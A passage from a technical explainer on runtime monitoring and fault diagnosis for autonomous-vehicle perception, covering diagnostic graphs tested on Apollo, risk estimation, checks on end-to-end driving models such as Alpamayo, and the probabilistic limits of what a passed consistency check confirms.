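where each f is 1 if that failure mode is active and 0 otherwise. With Weaker-OR tests, every failed test requires at least one active failure mode in its scope, while a passed test adds no requirement. If the camera disagrees with both lidar and radar, one camera fault explains both failed tests. The alternative needs two faults, in lidar and radar, so the method chooses the camera. If all three tests fail, there are three equally small explanations, and the software has to pick one or report them all.

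The search time can grow very quickly with the number of failure modes, but a perception system has at most a few hundred, so a standard solver is fast enough. A more serious weakness is that the method treats all faults as equally likely, so it would choose one extremely rare fault over two common ones.

The second method uses a factor graph, which assigns a probability to every combination of faults f, given the syndrome z:

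P(f | z) = (1/Z) × product of P(zₖ | f) over all tests × product of the prior factors

The prior factors describe how often faults occur, alone or together, and Z scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the camera is wrong in 5% of frames, the lidar in 2% and the radar in 10%, all independently. A comparison fails in 2% of cases if both channels are right, 95% if one is wrong and 50% if both are wrong. The camera disagrees with lidar and radar, which agree with each other. The two main explanations then have these weights:

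- Camera only: 0.05 × 0.98 × 0.90 for the faults, times 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98 for the tests, which gives 0.0390.
- Lidar and radar: 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.10 for the faults, times 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.50 for the tests, which gives 0.0009.

All eight combinations together add up to 0.0404, so the probabilities are 96% for the camera and 2% for lidar and radar.

Now suppose that lidar and radar share a computer that makes both of them wrong in 2% of frames, and that the lidar has no other faults. Each channel is wrong as often as before, but the probability that lidar and radar are at fault rises from 2% to 17%. Software that outputs only the most likely explanation would still identify the camera as faulty, and the planner would receive no indication that this diagnosis is less certain. The prior factors can account for common-cause failures only if someone has measured how often they occur.

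Antonante and colleagues learned the factors from labelled simulations. To find the most likely combination, they used belief propagation, in which neighbouring nodes repeatedly exchange information about which states are likely. It is exact if the graph has no loops and usually a good approximation otherwise.

The third method trains a graph neural network to predict the active failure modes directly. The graph has a node for every failure mode and every test result, and it connects all nodes that belong to the same relation. Each test node starts with numbers that encode pass or fail, and each failure mode node starts with numbers that encode how often that fault occurred in the training data. In each round, every node updates its numbers from those of its neighbours, using functions learned in training. After several rounds, a final layer classifies each failure mode as active or inactive.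 Antonante and colleagues tried four such networks, and GraphSAGE had the highest overall accuracy on single frames.

### Results with Apollo

They tested all three methods on Apollo in a driving simulator that supplied the ground truth. The graph covered four modules: the camera, lidar and radar detectors and the fusion step. Each module had one failure mode, and each of the four object lists had three (misdetected, misplaced and misclassified objects), for a total of 16.

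The lists form six pairs, and three tests per pair give 18 tests. The first test compares the number of objects in the region both sensors can see. The second matches objects between the two lists and fails if the positions of any matched objects differ by at least 2.5 m. The third fails if the classes of any matched objects differ. If the camera misses a pedestrian but reports a phantom object elsewhere in the region, the number of objects is still right, so the first test can pass. The position test may then fail instead, which would suggest the wrong kind of fault.

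They ran the tests every 0.3 s in ten difficult scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck or two turkeys walking onto the road. They used 1,320 of the resulting 1,650 graphs for training, 165 for validation and 165 for testing. They also tried two simple rules. One treats every failure mode in the scope of a failed test as active. The other ranks radar as most reliable, then fusion, lidar and camera, and always treats the lower-ranked member of a disagreeing pair as faulty.

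In this table, identification accuracy is the share of failure modes that a method classified correctly, and detection accuracy measures only whether it recognised that something was wrong:

| Method | Identification, overall | Identification, outputs | Identification, modules | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.30% | 96.72% | 83.03% | 76.67% |
| GraphSAGE | 92.84% | 96.46% | 81.97% | 76.67% |
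| Reliability ranking | 92.39% | 94.65% | 85.61% | 89.09% |
| Smallest fault set | 91.06% | 93.69% | 83.18% | 89.09% |
| Suspect everything | 84.85% | 89.09% | 72.12% | 89.09% |

The factor graph's accuracy is less than one percentage point higher than the reliability ranking's overall, and the ranking did better for modules. High accuracy is also easy to reach here, because most failure modes are inactive most of the time. Antonante and colleagues report that the factor graph had a precision of 85.22%, the share of reported faults that were real, and a recall of 67.12%, the share of real faults it found. These percentages match 146 real output faults among the 1,980 output failure modes in the test set, with the factor graph finding 98 of them and reporting 17 that weren't there. A monitor that never reported a fault would have been 92.6% accurate for outputs.

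Simple rules do well at detection because they raise an alarm as soon as one test fails, and naming too many components does not lower their detection score. The factor graph may treat a single failed test as a false alarm. Its detection score is also low because its results for modules can contradict its results for outputs. The researchers counted a module as faulty exactly when its output was faulty, so any frame with a faulty output also had a faulty module, and vice versa. Yet the factor graph was right about whether a frame contained a fault in 88.48% of frames based on its results for outputs, but in only 64.85% based on its results for modules. Deriving the module faults from the output faults would remove this contradiction.

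Joining two frames raised the factor graph's overall accuracy only slightly, to 93.60%, on a separate test set. The best method's precision on outputs rose more, from about 90% to 97%. The factor graph took under 1 ms per single-frame graph, so it adds negligible computation.

The Apollo graph's diagnosability, the largest number of active failure modes it is guaranteed to identify, is 5 with OR tests, 3 with Weak-OR tests and 0 with Weaker-OR tests. A camera that misses the pedestrian activates two failure modes, one for its list and one for its module. If the fusion step relies on the camera and drops the pedestrian too, this single camera error leads to four active failure modes, more than the three guaranteed with Weak-OR tests. The syndrome can then be the same as if lidar and radar had both reported a phantom.

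### How many mistakes to expect

Diagnosability is a worst-case measure and is of little use for tests that can fail at random, because almost any syndrome can then occur with any faults. For this case, Antonante and colleagues bound the average number of mistakes, meaning failure modes that the method classifies wrongly. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

H ≤ Ĥ + N √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

where H is the expected number of mistakes per graph, Ĥ the average number in the test data, N the number of failure modes and n the number of test graphs. The second term is the slack, an allowance for having tested on a limited sample. With 16 failure modes and 95% confidence, it is

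- 16 × √(3.69 / 330) = 1.7 mistakes for 165 graphs, and
- 16 × √(3.69 / 3,300) = 0.5 mistakes for 1,650 graphs.

The factor graph's accuracy of 93.30% corresponds to an average of 1.1 mistakes per graph, which gives a bound of 2.8 mistakes with the 165 test graphs. Antonante and colleagues consider outputs and modules separately and report bounds below one mistake for most methods. But for the 12 output failure modes, the slack at 95% confidence is already 1.3 with 165 graphs. Using all 1,650 graphs would reduce the slack, but the formula is valid only for data not used to train the method.

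The formula also requires independent samples, and successive frames of one drive are not independent. At one graph every 0.3 s, 1,650 graphs cover about eight minutes of driving. If a typical error lasts 3 s, ten successive graphs contain little more information than one. The whole dataset would then be equivalent to about 165 independent samples, and the slack would be 1.7 instead of 0.5. Antonante and colleagues also split the data by graph rather than by scenario, so the test set may contain near-copies of training graphs. The bound applies only to the mix of situations in the data, here ten simulated scenarios.

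### A deer on the road

They also tried the factor graph on a scenario that was not in the dataset, in which a deer crosses the road ahead of the car. Apollo's camera channel never detected it. The sequence was:

1. The deer was in view of the radar and the camera but not yet of the lidar. The radar detected it and the camera did not, so the comparison failed. The monitor correctly identified the camera as faulty, 7.19 s before the collision.
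2. As the car approached, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. Neither lidar nor camera detected it. Their lists agreed, every test passed, and the alarm stopped.
3. The deer came back into the radar's view, and the alarm resumed.

The car was travelling at 8.43 m/s and could have stopped in 1.4 s, so the first alarm came early enough. But a car that brakes only while the alarm is active would have released its brakes in the second step. Antonante and colleagues suggest improving the test so that it doesn't drop an object that leaves one sensor's view. A check for unexplained disappearances could do this if it stored the radar detection, which would have been the car's only evidence of the deer in the second step.

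In ten repetitions at different times of day and in different weather, the alarm came an average of 7.54 s before the collision, with no false alarms. Ten runs of one scenario are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. All these results come from simulation, and tests on real data remain future work.

### Locating faults with other kinds of evidence

The gap in the deer scenario arose because no working sensor covered the spot. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) criticises diagnostic graphs for relying on redundant sensors, which can be expensive. Its method predicts what each test would show under each possible fault and compares these predictions with the actual results. It can also choose a robot movement that makes the predictions differ more from one fault to another.

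For example, suppose a space robot's camera suddenly finds very few distinct points to track. The camera may be damaged, or it may be pointing at a smooth surface. If the robot turns towards rougher ground and the points return, the camera is probably fine. Han and colleagues score each possible movement by how informative it would be, minus a penalty for straying from the planned path.

The method requires data on how each test behaves under each fault, which engineers can collect by creating the faults deliberately. It also assumes only one fault is present at a time, so it doesn't cover fog that affects two sensors at once. A space robot may have time to turn and look again, but the car in the running example would reach the pedestrian in 2.7 s.

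*Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simpler kind of graph, used on automated shuttles, that records which components depend on which others. If a component is in an error state, the software sets everything that depends on it to "ignore", so that one broken sensor doesn't set off a series of further alarms. This shows which component the fault affected directly, provided some module has recognised the fault. If two sensors disagree but both appear healthy, the dependencies alone don't show which one is wrong.

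### Which faults matter to the car

Many faults make no difference to the car's path, so locating a fault doesn't settle how the car should react. The 2021 study by Antonante and colleagues classed a disagreement as critical if the object was in the car's own lane and non-critical if it was elsewhere on the road. In simulations with an overturned truck blocking the lane, Apollo failed to detect the truck in 14 of 20 runs and crashed each time. The monitor would have prevented nearly all of these crashes, with average warning times of about 4 s. Between 92% and 100% of its critical alarms were correct, depending on the conditions. The rate was lowest in rain, when Apollo sometimes wrongly detected the wet road as an obstacle.

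A rule based on lanes overlooks a pedestrian who is about to step into the lane. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* therefore compares possible futures of the perceived scene with those of an alternative scene in which the software has corrected the fault. The measure of risk is

R = P(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

where A is the danger in the perceived scene and B the danger in the alternative one, based for example on how close other road users come and how fast. The threshold θ is the level that A stays below in, say, 99% of futures. If the camera has missed a pedestrian in the lane, A is low and B is high, so R is close to 1. A dangerous manoeuvre by a correctly detected car raises both A and B, so it doesn't count as a perception problem.

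The researchers created 100 simulated scenarios with perception faults, 24 of which ended in a collision. Their method raised an alarm in 22 of these 24 and in 5 of the 76 harmless ones. The alarm came a mean of 4.72 s and a median of 3.03 s before the collision. A simpler method that compared collision probabilities also found 22 of the 24 but raised false alarms in 57 harmless scenarios.

These results assume that the car has located the fault correctly. The researchers didn't run a diagnostic graph, and they generated the alternative scene by adding a little noise to the ground truth. With a real diagnostic graph, a wrong diagnosis would carry over into the risk estimate. If the software mistook the pedestrian detected by the radar for a phantom, the alternative scene would have an empty lane too, and the estimated risk would be low. The calculation also took 0.29 s on average, during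 which the car in the running example travels 4.4 m.

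## Monitoring end-to-end driving models

Most consistency checks need a list of detected objects, but some driving software doesn't produce one. An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs a trajectory, the positions the car should reach over the next few seconds. If the model fails to detect a pedestrian standing 40 m ahead, it outputs the same trajectory as it would for an empty lane, continuing at 15 m/s through the pedestrian's position. The trajectory contains no objects that a check could match with another sensor's detections, follow over time or test for plausible size.

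### What driving models still output

Some of these models, such as Wayve's LINGO-2 and NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, also output text (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, *Drive the Thoughts*, 2026). The paper studies Alpamayo 1.5, which NVIDIA released in March 2026. At each planning step, the model outputs a trajectory for the next 6.4 s and a short reason, for example that the car should slow down because the traffic light is red. The reason may mention an object or two, but it doesn't list everything on the road. The model's weights are public, so engineers can also read the values inside the network. With a model they can only query, they may get only the trajectory.

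A check can compare the trajectory with several things, and each comparison can pass although the model has missed the pedestrian:

| Trajectory compared with | What the check needs | How it can miss the error |
|---|---|---|
| The previous trajectory | Trajectories only | Both drive on |
| The stated reason | A model that outputs text | The reason is that the lane is clear |
| Trajectories for altered images or reworded instructions | Extra runs of the model | All of them drive on |
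| Objects decoded from the model's internal features | Access to the network and labelled data | The features contain no trace of the pedestrian |
| Obstacles from a separate detector | A second perception channel | The detector misses the pedestrian too |

### Comparing successive plans

If a model plans further ahead than the time until its next plan, successive plans overlap. The check measures how far apart they place the car at the same moments:

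D = average of ‖p_new(τ) − p_old(τ)‖ over all shared moments τ

Suppose the model plans a position for every half second up to 2.5 s ahead, and makes a new plan every 0.5 s. The two plans then share four moments, 1.0 to 2.5 s after the first plan. Consider three situations:

- **Wavering.** The first plan passes the pedestrian on the left, with the car 0.3, 0.9, 1.6 and 2.0 m left of its original line. The second passes on the right, with the car 0.1, 0.6, 1.3 and 2.0 m right of that line.
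- **A legitimate change of mind.** The lane is empty at first, so the first plan continues at 15 m/s. After 0.5 s, a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, and the second plan brakes at 6 m/s².
- **A steady error.** The pedestrian is in the lane throughout, but both plans continue at 15 m/s.

| Situation | Gap at 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering | 0.4 m | 1.5 m | 2.9 m | 4.0 m | 2.2 m |
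| Change of mind | 0.8 m | 3.0 m | 6.8 m | 12.0 m | 5.6 m |
| Steady error | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |

D is largest for the correct emergency stop and smallest for the most dangerous plan. A threshold on a single comparison therefore can't flag the wavering without also flagging the stop.

Adding up D over several comparisons helps distinguish a wavering model from an emergency stop. Once the car has started to brake, the next plans also include braking and add almost nothing to the total, while a model that keeps switching sides adds about 2.2 m each time. After three comparisons, the wavering model's total is 6.6 m, which exceeds the 5.6 m of the emergency stop. But the third comparison comes 1.5 s after the first plan, when a car that hasn't slowed down is 17.5 m from the pedestrian and can no longer stop in time.

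Some models draw each plan at random from many plausible ones. If passing on the left and on the right are equally good, two draws can differ widely although nothing has changed. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares whole batches of plans. Its monitor for robots, Sentinel, includes a measure called STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency). At each step, STAC draws a batch of plans, calculates a statistical distance between this batch and the previous one over the period both cover, and adds the result to a running total. The distance is small if both batches are split evenly between left and right, and large if nearly all plans go left in one batch and right in the next.

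The monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold that only 5% of successful runs reached during calibration. This limits false alarms in new runs that resemble the calibration runs, but it does not guarantee that the monitor will detect any given share of failures.

All the test results come from robots that handle objects, not from driving. In a simulated task where two robots close a box, STAC found 99% of failures and raised no alarm in 94% of successful runs. On a real robot pushing a chair, it found 8 of 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. The researchers had only 10 successful runs for calibrating STAC on the real robot, so even setting the alarm threshold at the highest total observed in those runs guarantees only that at most one successful run in 11 triggers an alarm.

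STAC did much worse when the robots failed steadily, for example by moving confidently to the wrong place. In simulated tests that mostly produced such failures, it found only 44% of them. Sentinel therefore also sends video of the run to a vision-language model and asks whether the robot is making progress. Together, STAC and the vision-language model found 93%. GPT-4o, one of the vision-language models used, took 14 s on average to answer. That delay may be acceptable for a robot slowly failing to close a box, but it is far too long for the car.

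### Checking the trajectory against the stated reason

If a model outputs that it is changing to the left lane but its trajectory stays in the right lane, at least one of the two outputs is wrong. To measure how often this happens, Yu and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated scenes rebuilt from real drives and collected 150 pairs, each with a reason and a trajectory.

Consistency with a bad reason doesn't make a trajectory any better, so they first judged the reasons alone. A reason counted as reliable if it matched the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. Only 100 of the 150 reasons met all three criteria. Of the other 50, 43 relied on something the images didn't support, such as a vehicle "ahead" that was in the next lane. Reasons for staying in the lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but reasons for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42.

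In 26 of the 100 reliable pairs, the trajectory did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of these 26 trajectories were unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 consistent ones (3%). Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign, although most inconsistent trajectories were safe.

These figures depend largely on one person's judgement. After a joint practice round, one annotator labelled the remaining pairs and a second independently labelled 10 of them. They agreed on all 10 for consistency and safety and on 9 for reliability. Ten agreements out of 10 are compatible with a true agreement rate of 74%. In a separate set of hazardous scenes, the annotators agreed on consistency in 14 of 18 cases and on reliability in 13 of 19.

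The test of the monitors also left out 8 of the 17 unsafe trajectories in the full set, because they belonged to pairs with an unreliable reason. A car on the road has no annotator to filter out such pairs.

To automate the comparison, Yu and colleagues gave a language model the reason and a numerical description of the trajectory, and had it score their consistency from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 raise an alarm. Raw coordinates caused many false alarms on bends. In one case, the stated manoeuvre was to move left around a bin, but the trajectory ended 6.6 m to the right of the car's original heading. The road curved to the right, and relative to the centre of its lane the car had moved 1.5 m to the left. Adding positions relative to the mapped lane improved the results for all four models that they tried as judges:

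| Judge, with lane positions | Inconsistent pairs found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Median time per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

Jev is much faster because it returns a probability for each score instead of generating text. It is the only judge timed that could roughly keep up with ten plans a second, but it wrongly flagged 30% of the consistent pairs. At ten plans a second, the car would get about three false alarms a second. Raising an alarm only after two inconsistent plans in a row can reduce false alarms. With Qwen as the judge, this rule raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but the share of inconsistent pairs found fell from 88% to 60%.

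If the model misses the pedestrian, its stated reason for keeping its speed may be that the lane is clear, and a trajectory that drives on is consistent with that. Agreement between reason and trajectory also means less for a model like Alpamayo-R1, an earlier version that NVIDIA rewarded during training for trajectories that matched its reasons. The text may also have no influence on the trajectory. Yu and colleagues cite VLADriveBench, a study that found that the reasoning shapes the actions of Alpamayo 1.5 but not those of ORION, another driving model.

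### Changing the image or the instruction

Engineers can also run the model on altered copies of the image, as they can with a detector, and compare the resulting trajectories. A slight change in brightness should leave the trajectory almost unchanged. Mirroring is a poor choice here because it turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic.

Models that take instructions in words can also be tested by rewording the instructions. "Turn right at the next junction" and "take the next right" should lead to the same plan. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested rewording on simulated robot arms, not in driving. One robot model, OpenVLA, completed 85.6% of a set of tasks with the instructions from its training, but only 47.6% with reworded ones.

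They then measured whether disagreement between plans for four wordings predicts failure. For this they used a stronger version of the model, OpenVLA-OFT, in 500 runs with an unfamiliar object on the table, 51 of which failed. At each replan, they compared only runs that were still going:

- **Replans 1 to 7.** Disagreement between wordings had an AUROC of about 0.60 to 0.62. Comparing successive plans, altering the image and disturbing the network's internal values did no better than guessing.
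- **From about replan 8.** The other signals became informative too.
- **From about replan 12.** Comparing successive plans and disturbing internal values overtook rewording, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.79.

Rewording needs no history, so it works even on the first plan, which has no earlier plan to compare with. But the early signal is weak. To find 80% of the failures using the first five replans, the monitor would also flag about 68% of the successful runs.

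The comparison at equal times matters because successful runs end early while failed ones continue to the time limit. In the same kind of task without the unfamiliar object, successful runs had a median of 13 replans and failed runs 28. Any score that takes the maximum over a whole run therefore tends to be higher for failures. With this scoring, comparing successive plans gave a perfect AUROC of 1.0. Over the first five replans, the AUROC dropped to 0.63, and with only 14 failures, that was not clearly better than guessing. STAC's running total also grows with the length of a run, so it could benefit from the same effect, but Li and colleagues didn't test it.

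Disagreement between wordings can also be a false alarm, because rewording an instruction can change the task. One of the researchers judged that this had happened in 78 of 240 rewordings, although a language model had approved them. A model may also respond consistently only because it ignores the instruction. In one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT fetched the original task's object 96% of the time even when the instruction named a different one.

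The test has a more basic limit for the car, because an instruction to turn right at the next junction contains no information about the pedestrian, and rewording it leaves the image unchanged. If the model can't recognise the pedestrian in that image, it may plan to drive on under every wording. Running several wordings also takes longer. OpenVLA-OFT needed 0.30 s for four, compared with 0.10 s for one.

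### Reading the model's internal features

A driving model has to extract information about the road from its sensors, even if it never outputs that information. Engineers can train a small decoder to turn the model's internal features into an object list, using images with labelled objects. The usual checks then apply to the decoded list, and a further check can compare it with the trajectory:

| Decoded list | Trajectory | Possible explanations |
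|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the lane | Brakes | The model has responded to a real pedestrian or to a phantom |
| Pedestrian in the lane | Drives on | The plan ignores the pedestrian, or the decoder has produced a phantom |
| No pedestrian | Brakes | The decoder has missed the pedestrian, or the car is braking for another reason |
| No pedestrian | Drives on | The lane is empty, or both have missed the pedestrian |

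The second row shows why a correct decoded list isn't enough. The decoder and the model's planning part read the same features but can use them differently. The decoder may find a faint trace of the pedestrian that has no effect on the trajectory. To test this, engineers can alter the features so that the decoded pedestrian disappears and see whether the trajectory changes. If it doesn't, the decoded list is a poor guide to what the plan depends on.

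A monitor can also use features without decoding any objects. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, start from the fact that a trained encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and that similar scenes tend to have similar embeddings. An engineer defines a concept with a few reference images. The concept counts as present in the current image if

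min ‖z − z_ref‖ ≤ ε

where z is the embedding of the current image, z_ref that of a reference image, and the minimum is over all reference images. Temporal logic then combines such conditions into rules. In their example, the rule is that a robot must not be grasping an object at any time, and ε is 0.409. The distances to images of an empty gripper are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427 in four successive frames, so the rule fails in the fourth.

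The threshold is chosen from labelled recordings, either to balance missed detections against false ones or to favour finding the concept whenever it is present. In a simple two-dimensional simulation of a car-like robot, the second option raised the share of goal states that the monitor recognised from 83% to 93%, but lowered the share of its detections that were correct from 87% to 79%. The other tests used robot arms. On five recorded tasks with real arms, the monitor identified the phases of the task with an average F1 score of 0.81 (a score of 1 means no missed or false detections). It got the order of the phases right in four of the five tasks.

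None of these tests involved road driving, where a tiny difference between two images can be important. At 40 m, the pedestrian's box in the running example measures 15 by 45 pixels, less than 0.1% of a 1,280 by 720 pixel image. The embeddings of a road with and without the pedestrian could be closer together than those of the same road in sun and in rain. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well the encoder separates the relevant concepts.

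In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate physical quantities, such as the distance to a pedestrian, from images. They then use labelled recordings to work out how much to subtract for estimation errors. Suppose the rule is that the car has stayed at least 2 m from any pedestrian over the last three frames. If the estimated distances are 3.1, 2.8 and 2.9 m and the allowance for error is 0.5 m, the car was never closer than 2.3 m, so the rule holds with a margin of 0.3 m.

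The method can evaluate many rules without new training. Estimating each frame separately gave tighter bounds for rules about short periods, but for long periods, estimating the result for the whole period directly gave bounds up to four times tighter. Both versions reached the guaranteed reliability on recorded Waymo drives, though the guarantee holds only on average over drives like those used for calibration.

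### Checking the trajectory against a separate detector

A separate detector, such as the simple lidar algorithm that can check Apollo's object list, can test whether the planned path is clear. If the detector reports an obstacle at 40 m and the planned trajectory reaches that point after 2.7 s without slowing down, the check fails. This is the only one of the five comparisons that uses evidence from another sensor.

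A monitor should test the planned path and not just the area ahead. Yu and colleagues included a simple monitor of the second kind, which raises an alarm if any road user is in the area that the car could reach within 2 s. In the 100 reliable pairs, it flagged 4 of the 9 unsafe trajectories and 33 of the 91 safe ones. It ignores the planned trajectory, so it can raise an alarm even when the car already plans to brake for the road user. At 15 m/s, the area is also only 30 m long, so the monitor would first flag the pedestrian when the car is 2.75 m, or 0.18 s, from the last point at which it can stop with its 1 m reserve.

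A more advanced monitor, Argus, compares the planned trajectory with the predicted movements of other road users and can hand control to a backup system. Yu and colleagues didn't test it because their simulator didn't provide some of the information it needs, so their results don't show how well a good monitor of this type performs.

### Restating the assumption for trajectories

Without an object list, a safety argument can't assume that listed positions are within 1 m of the truth or that a pedestrian is missing from at most 8 lists in a row. The assumption has to describe the trajectory. For a pedestrian standing in the car's path at a true distance d, a trajectory is acceptable if

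s(τ) ≤ d − m for every planned moment τ, and the car has stopped by the last one

where s(τ) is the distance the car will have travelled by time τ and m is the gap it should leave. With a gap of 1 m, ten plans a second and the same brakes as before, the car can again tolerate 8 unacceptable trajectories in a row, provided it keeps braking once it has started. Each trajectory must also cover at least 3 s, because the car needs 0.5 s to start braking and 2.5 s to stop.

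This assumption requires more of the neural network than the old one, because the planning now happens inside the network. Engineers can prove only that the car follows an acceptable trajectory and stops. However, some perception errors no longer violate the assumption. For example, it still holds if the network confuses a pedestrian with a cyclist but the car stops in time.

Developers can test the assumption in simulation, where d is known. On the road, d is unknown and can't be worked out from steady plans or a matching reason, so a direct check needs an independent perception channel to estimate it. If the lidar channel measures the distance to the pedestrian as 40.3 m with an error of at most 0.5 m, the true distance is at least 39.8 m, and the trajectory has to end within 38.8 m. If it doesn't, a simple controller can brake while the car can still stop in time.

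The argument about avoiding obstacles then depends on the same assumptions as for an object list, namely the lidar channel's position error and longest miss, and needs no assumptions about the driving model. It covers only what the lidar can detect, so the argument for red lights still depends on the model's trajectory or on another camera channel.

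## What a passed check confirms

Suppose the camera channel places a pedestrian at 40 m and the lidar channel places the same pedestrian at 46 m. If both were within 1 m of the truth, they would differ by at most 2 m, so at least one is off by more than 1 m. We can conclude this without knowing the true distance or any error rate, but only if the comparison is sound. If the lidar data are 0.4 s older than their timestamp, the pedestrian really was 46 m away when the lidar measured the distance, and the fault is in the clock. A failed check therefore shows that at least one of the compared outputs, or the assumed relation between them, is wrong.

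A passed check is weaker evidence than a failed one. Correct channels agree, but so do channels that are wrong in the same way, so agreement alone does not show that the channels are correct. A pass confirms an assumption only when combined with further premises.

### The premises behind a pass

Written out with all its premises, the error bound from agreement between two channels is:

1. The camera and lidar distances differ by at most 0.5 m.
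2. Both sensors have a clear view of the pedestrian, and the software has paired the right entries.
3. The clocks, the calibration and any map or motion model used in the comparison are correct.
4. At least one of the two channels is within 0.5 m of the truth.
5. Therefore, both channels are within 1 m of the truth.

The car observes only the first line. Designers have to support the next three with other evidence.

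The second line matters most when both lists are empty, because two empty lists are evidence of an empty lane only if both sensors can see the lane. If a van hides the lane from the lidar, the lidar's empty list adds no evidence to the camera's.

An error in the third line can turn a fail into a pass. Suppose the pedestrian is at 40 m and the camera channel reports 41.5 m. A correct lidar channel would expose the camera's error. But if the lidar data are 0.1 s older than their timestamp, the lidar channel also reports 41.5 m, and the check passes.

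The fourth line limits the number of simultaneous faults, as the diagnosability of a diagnostic graph does. The usual argument for this limit is that the channels fail independently, but the failures of the networks that Gottschalk and colleagues tested were far from independent.

### Verdicts on the five assumptions

The same reasoning applies to each of the five forms that the perception-error assumption can take:

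| Assumption | What refutes it | What supports it | Premise the car cannot observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position error of at most 1 m | Two channels place the same object more than 2 m apart | Two channels agree to within 0.5 m | At least one channel is within 0.5 m of the truth |
| No miss longer than 8 frames | Nine lists in a row lack an object that other evidence shows was there | Every object from a second channel appears on the main list at least once in any nine lists | The second channel does not miss the same objects |
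| No phantom in the path | The lidar records bare road where the object should stand and behind it | A second sensor measures something solid at that place | The second sensor does not produce the same phantom |
| Error rate of at most q | Far more errors over many frames than q allows | Few errors over many frames | The check misses no more errors than it did in testing |
| A full error distribution | Errors of some size or duration occur much more often than the model predicts | Observed errors match the model in every condition it covers | Errors that leave no trace also follow the model |

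A single frame can refute the first and third assumptions, but it cannot confirm an error rate or a distribution. A frame has a 99% chance of being correct if the error rate is 1%, and a 90% chance if the rate is 10%, so one correct frame is only weak evidence for the lower rate. Developers need about 300 independent frames without an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%.

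On the road, the car counts failed checks instead of errors. Suppose 1% of frames are wrong, and the check catches 90% of them but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the correct frames. Then 5.9% of all frames fail the check. If the error rate doubles to 2%, this share rises only to 6.7%. It would rise by the same amount if the false-alarm rate went from 5% to 5.9% with the error rate still at 1%. Developers therefore can't work out the error rate from a long record of passes and failures alone. They also need to know what share of errors the check catches and how often it raises false alarms, and both may change with the conditions.

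### How often a passed frame is wrong

With those rates, we can calculate the probability of an error after a pass. Let p be the share of frames that are wrong, c the share of these that the check catches, and a its false-alarm rate. Then

P(wrong | pass) = p(1 − c) / [ p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − a) ]

Of 100,000 frames, 1,000 are wrong, and 100 of those pass the check. Of the 99,000 correct frames, 94,050 pass. The probability that a passed frame is wrong is therefore 100 / 94,150, or about 0.11%, which is about a ninth of the 1% probability before the check.

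Now suppose that 30% of the errors are common to all channels, and the check catches all the others. Then 300 wrong frames pass, and the probability that a passed frame is wrong is 300 / 94,350, or about 0.32%. This is three times the probability in the previous example, even though the check misses only the errors it cannot detect.

A stricter threshold cannot reject any of the 300 frames, because the channels agree perfectly in them. It only rejects more correct frames. If the false-alarm rate rises to 20%, the probability of an error after a pass rises to 0.38%.

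Waiting for several passes doesn't help either. Suppose a common error lasts for at least ten lists, while false alarms occur independently in each list. The common error passes all ten checks, but ten correct lists in a row all pass only 60% of the time. After ten passes in a row, the probability of an error is about 0.5%.

Evidence unaffected by the common cause does help. If a comparison with radar catches 200 of the 300 common-cause errors, the probability falls back to 0.11%, ignoring any false alarms from the new comparison.

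These averages can also hide dangerous conditions. If 2% of frames (2,000) are foggy and all 300 common errors occur in them, about 16% of the passed frames in fog are wrong. Every passed frame in clear weather is right, so the average error rate among passed frames is still only 0.32%.

### Combining confidence in several assumptions

The proof that the car stops in time needs two assumptions, one about position error and one about missed frames. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* describes how to combine monitors for such assumptions in three steps:

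1. Engineers prove that the system is safe if certain assumptions hold, and write down how the assumptions combine, for example "A₁ and A₂".
2. They build a monitor for each assumption that outputs a confidence, meaning an estimate of the probability that the assumption holds. They then calibrate it on labelled recordings, so that an assumption holds in about 90% of the cases where its monitor outputs 0.9.
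3. They combine the outputs with a formula that fits the way the assumptions combine.

For two assumptions that must both hold, the simplest formula is the product. With confidences of 0.95 and 0.90, it gives 0.855. This treats the assumptions as independent, which the paper considers cautious unless they share a cause of violations. How much a shared cause matters depends on whether the proof needs both assumptions or only one:

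| How violations occur | Probability that both hold | Probability that at least one holds |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.855 | 0.995 |
| Together as often as possible | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Never together | 0.85 | 1 |

When both assumptions must hold, the product of their probabilities is always close to the true probability in this example, and it underestimates that probability if the violations share a cause. Redundancy, however, needs only one channel to be right, so it fails when both are wrong. A shared cause can raise the probability of that failure to 5%, from the 0.5% calculated for independent violations.

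Calibration errors also add up. If each monitor's confidence is wrong by at most e₁ or e₂, and the product of the two confidences is x, the paper proves that

P(both hold) ≥ (x − e₁)(x − e₂)

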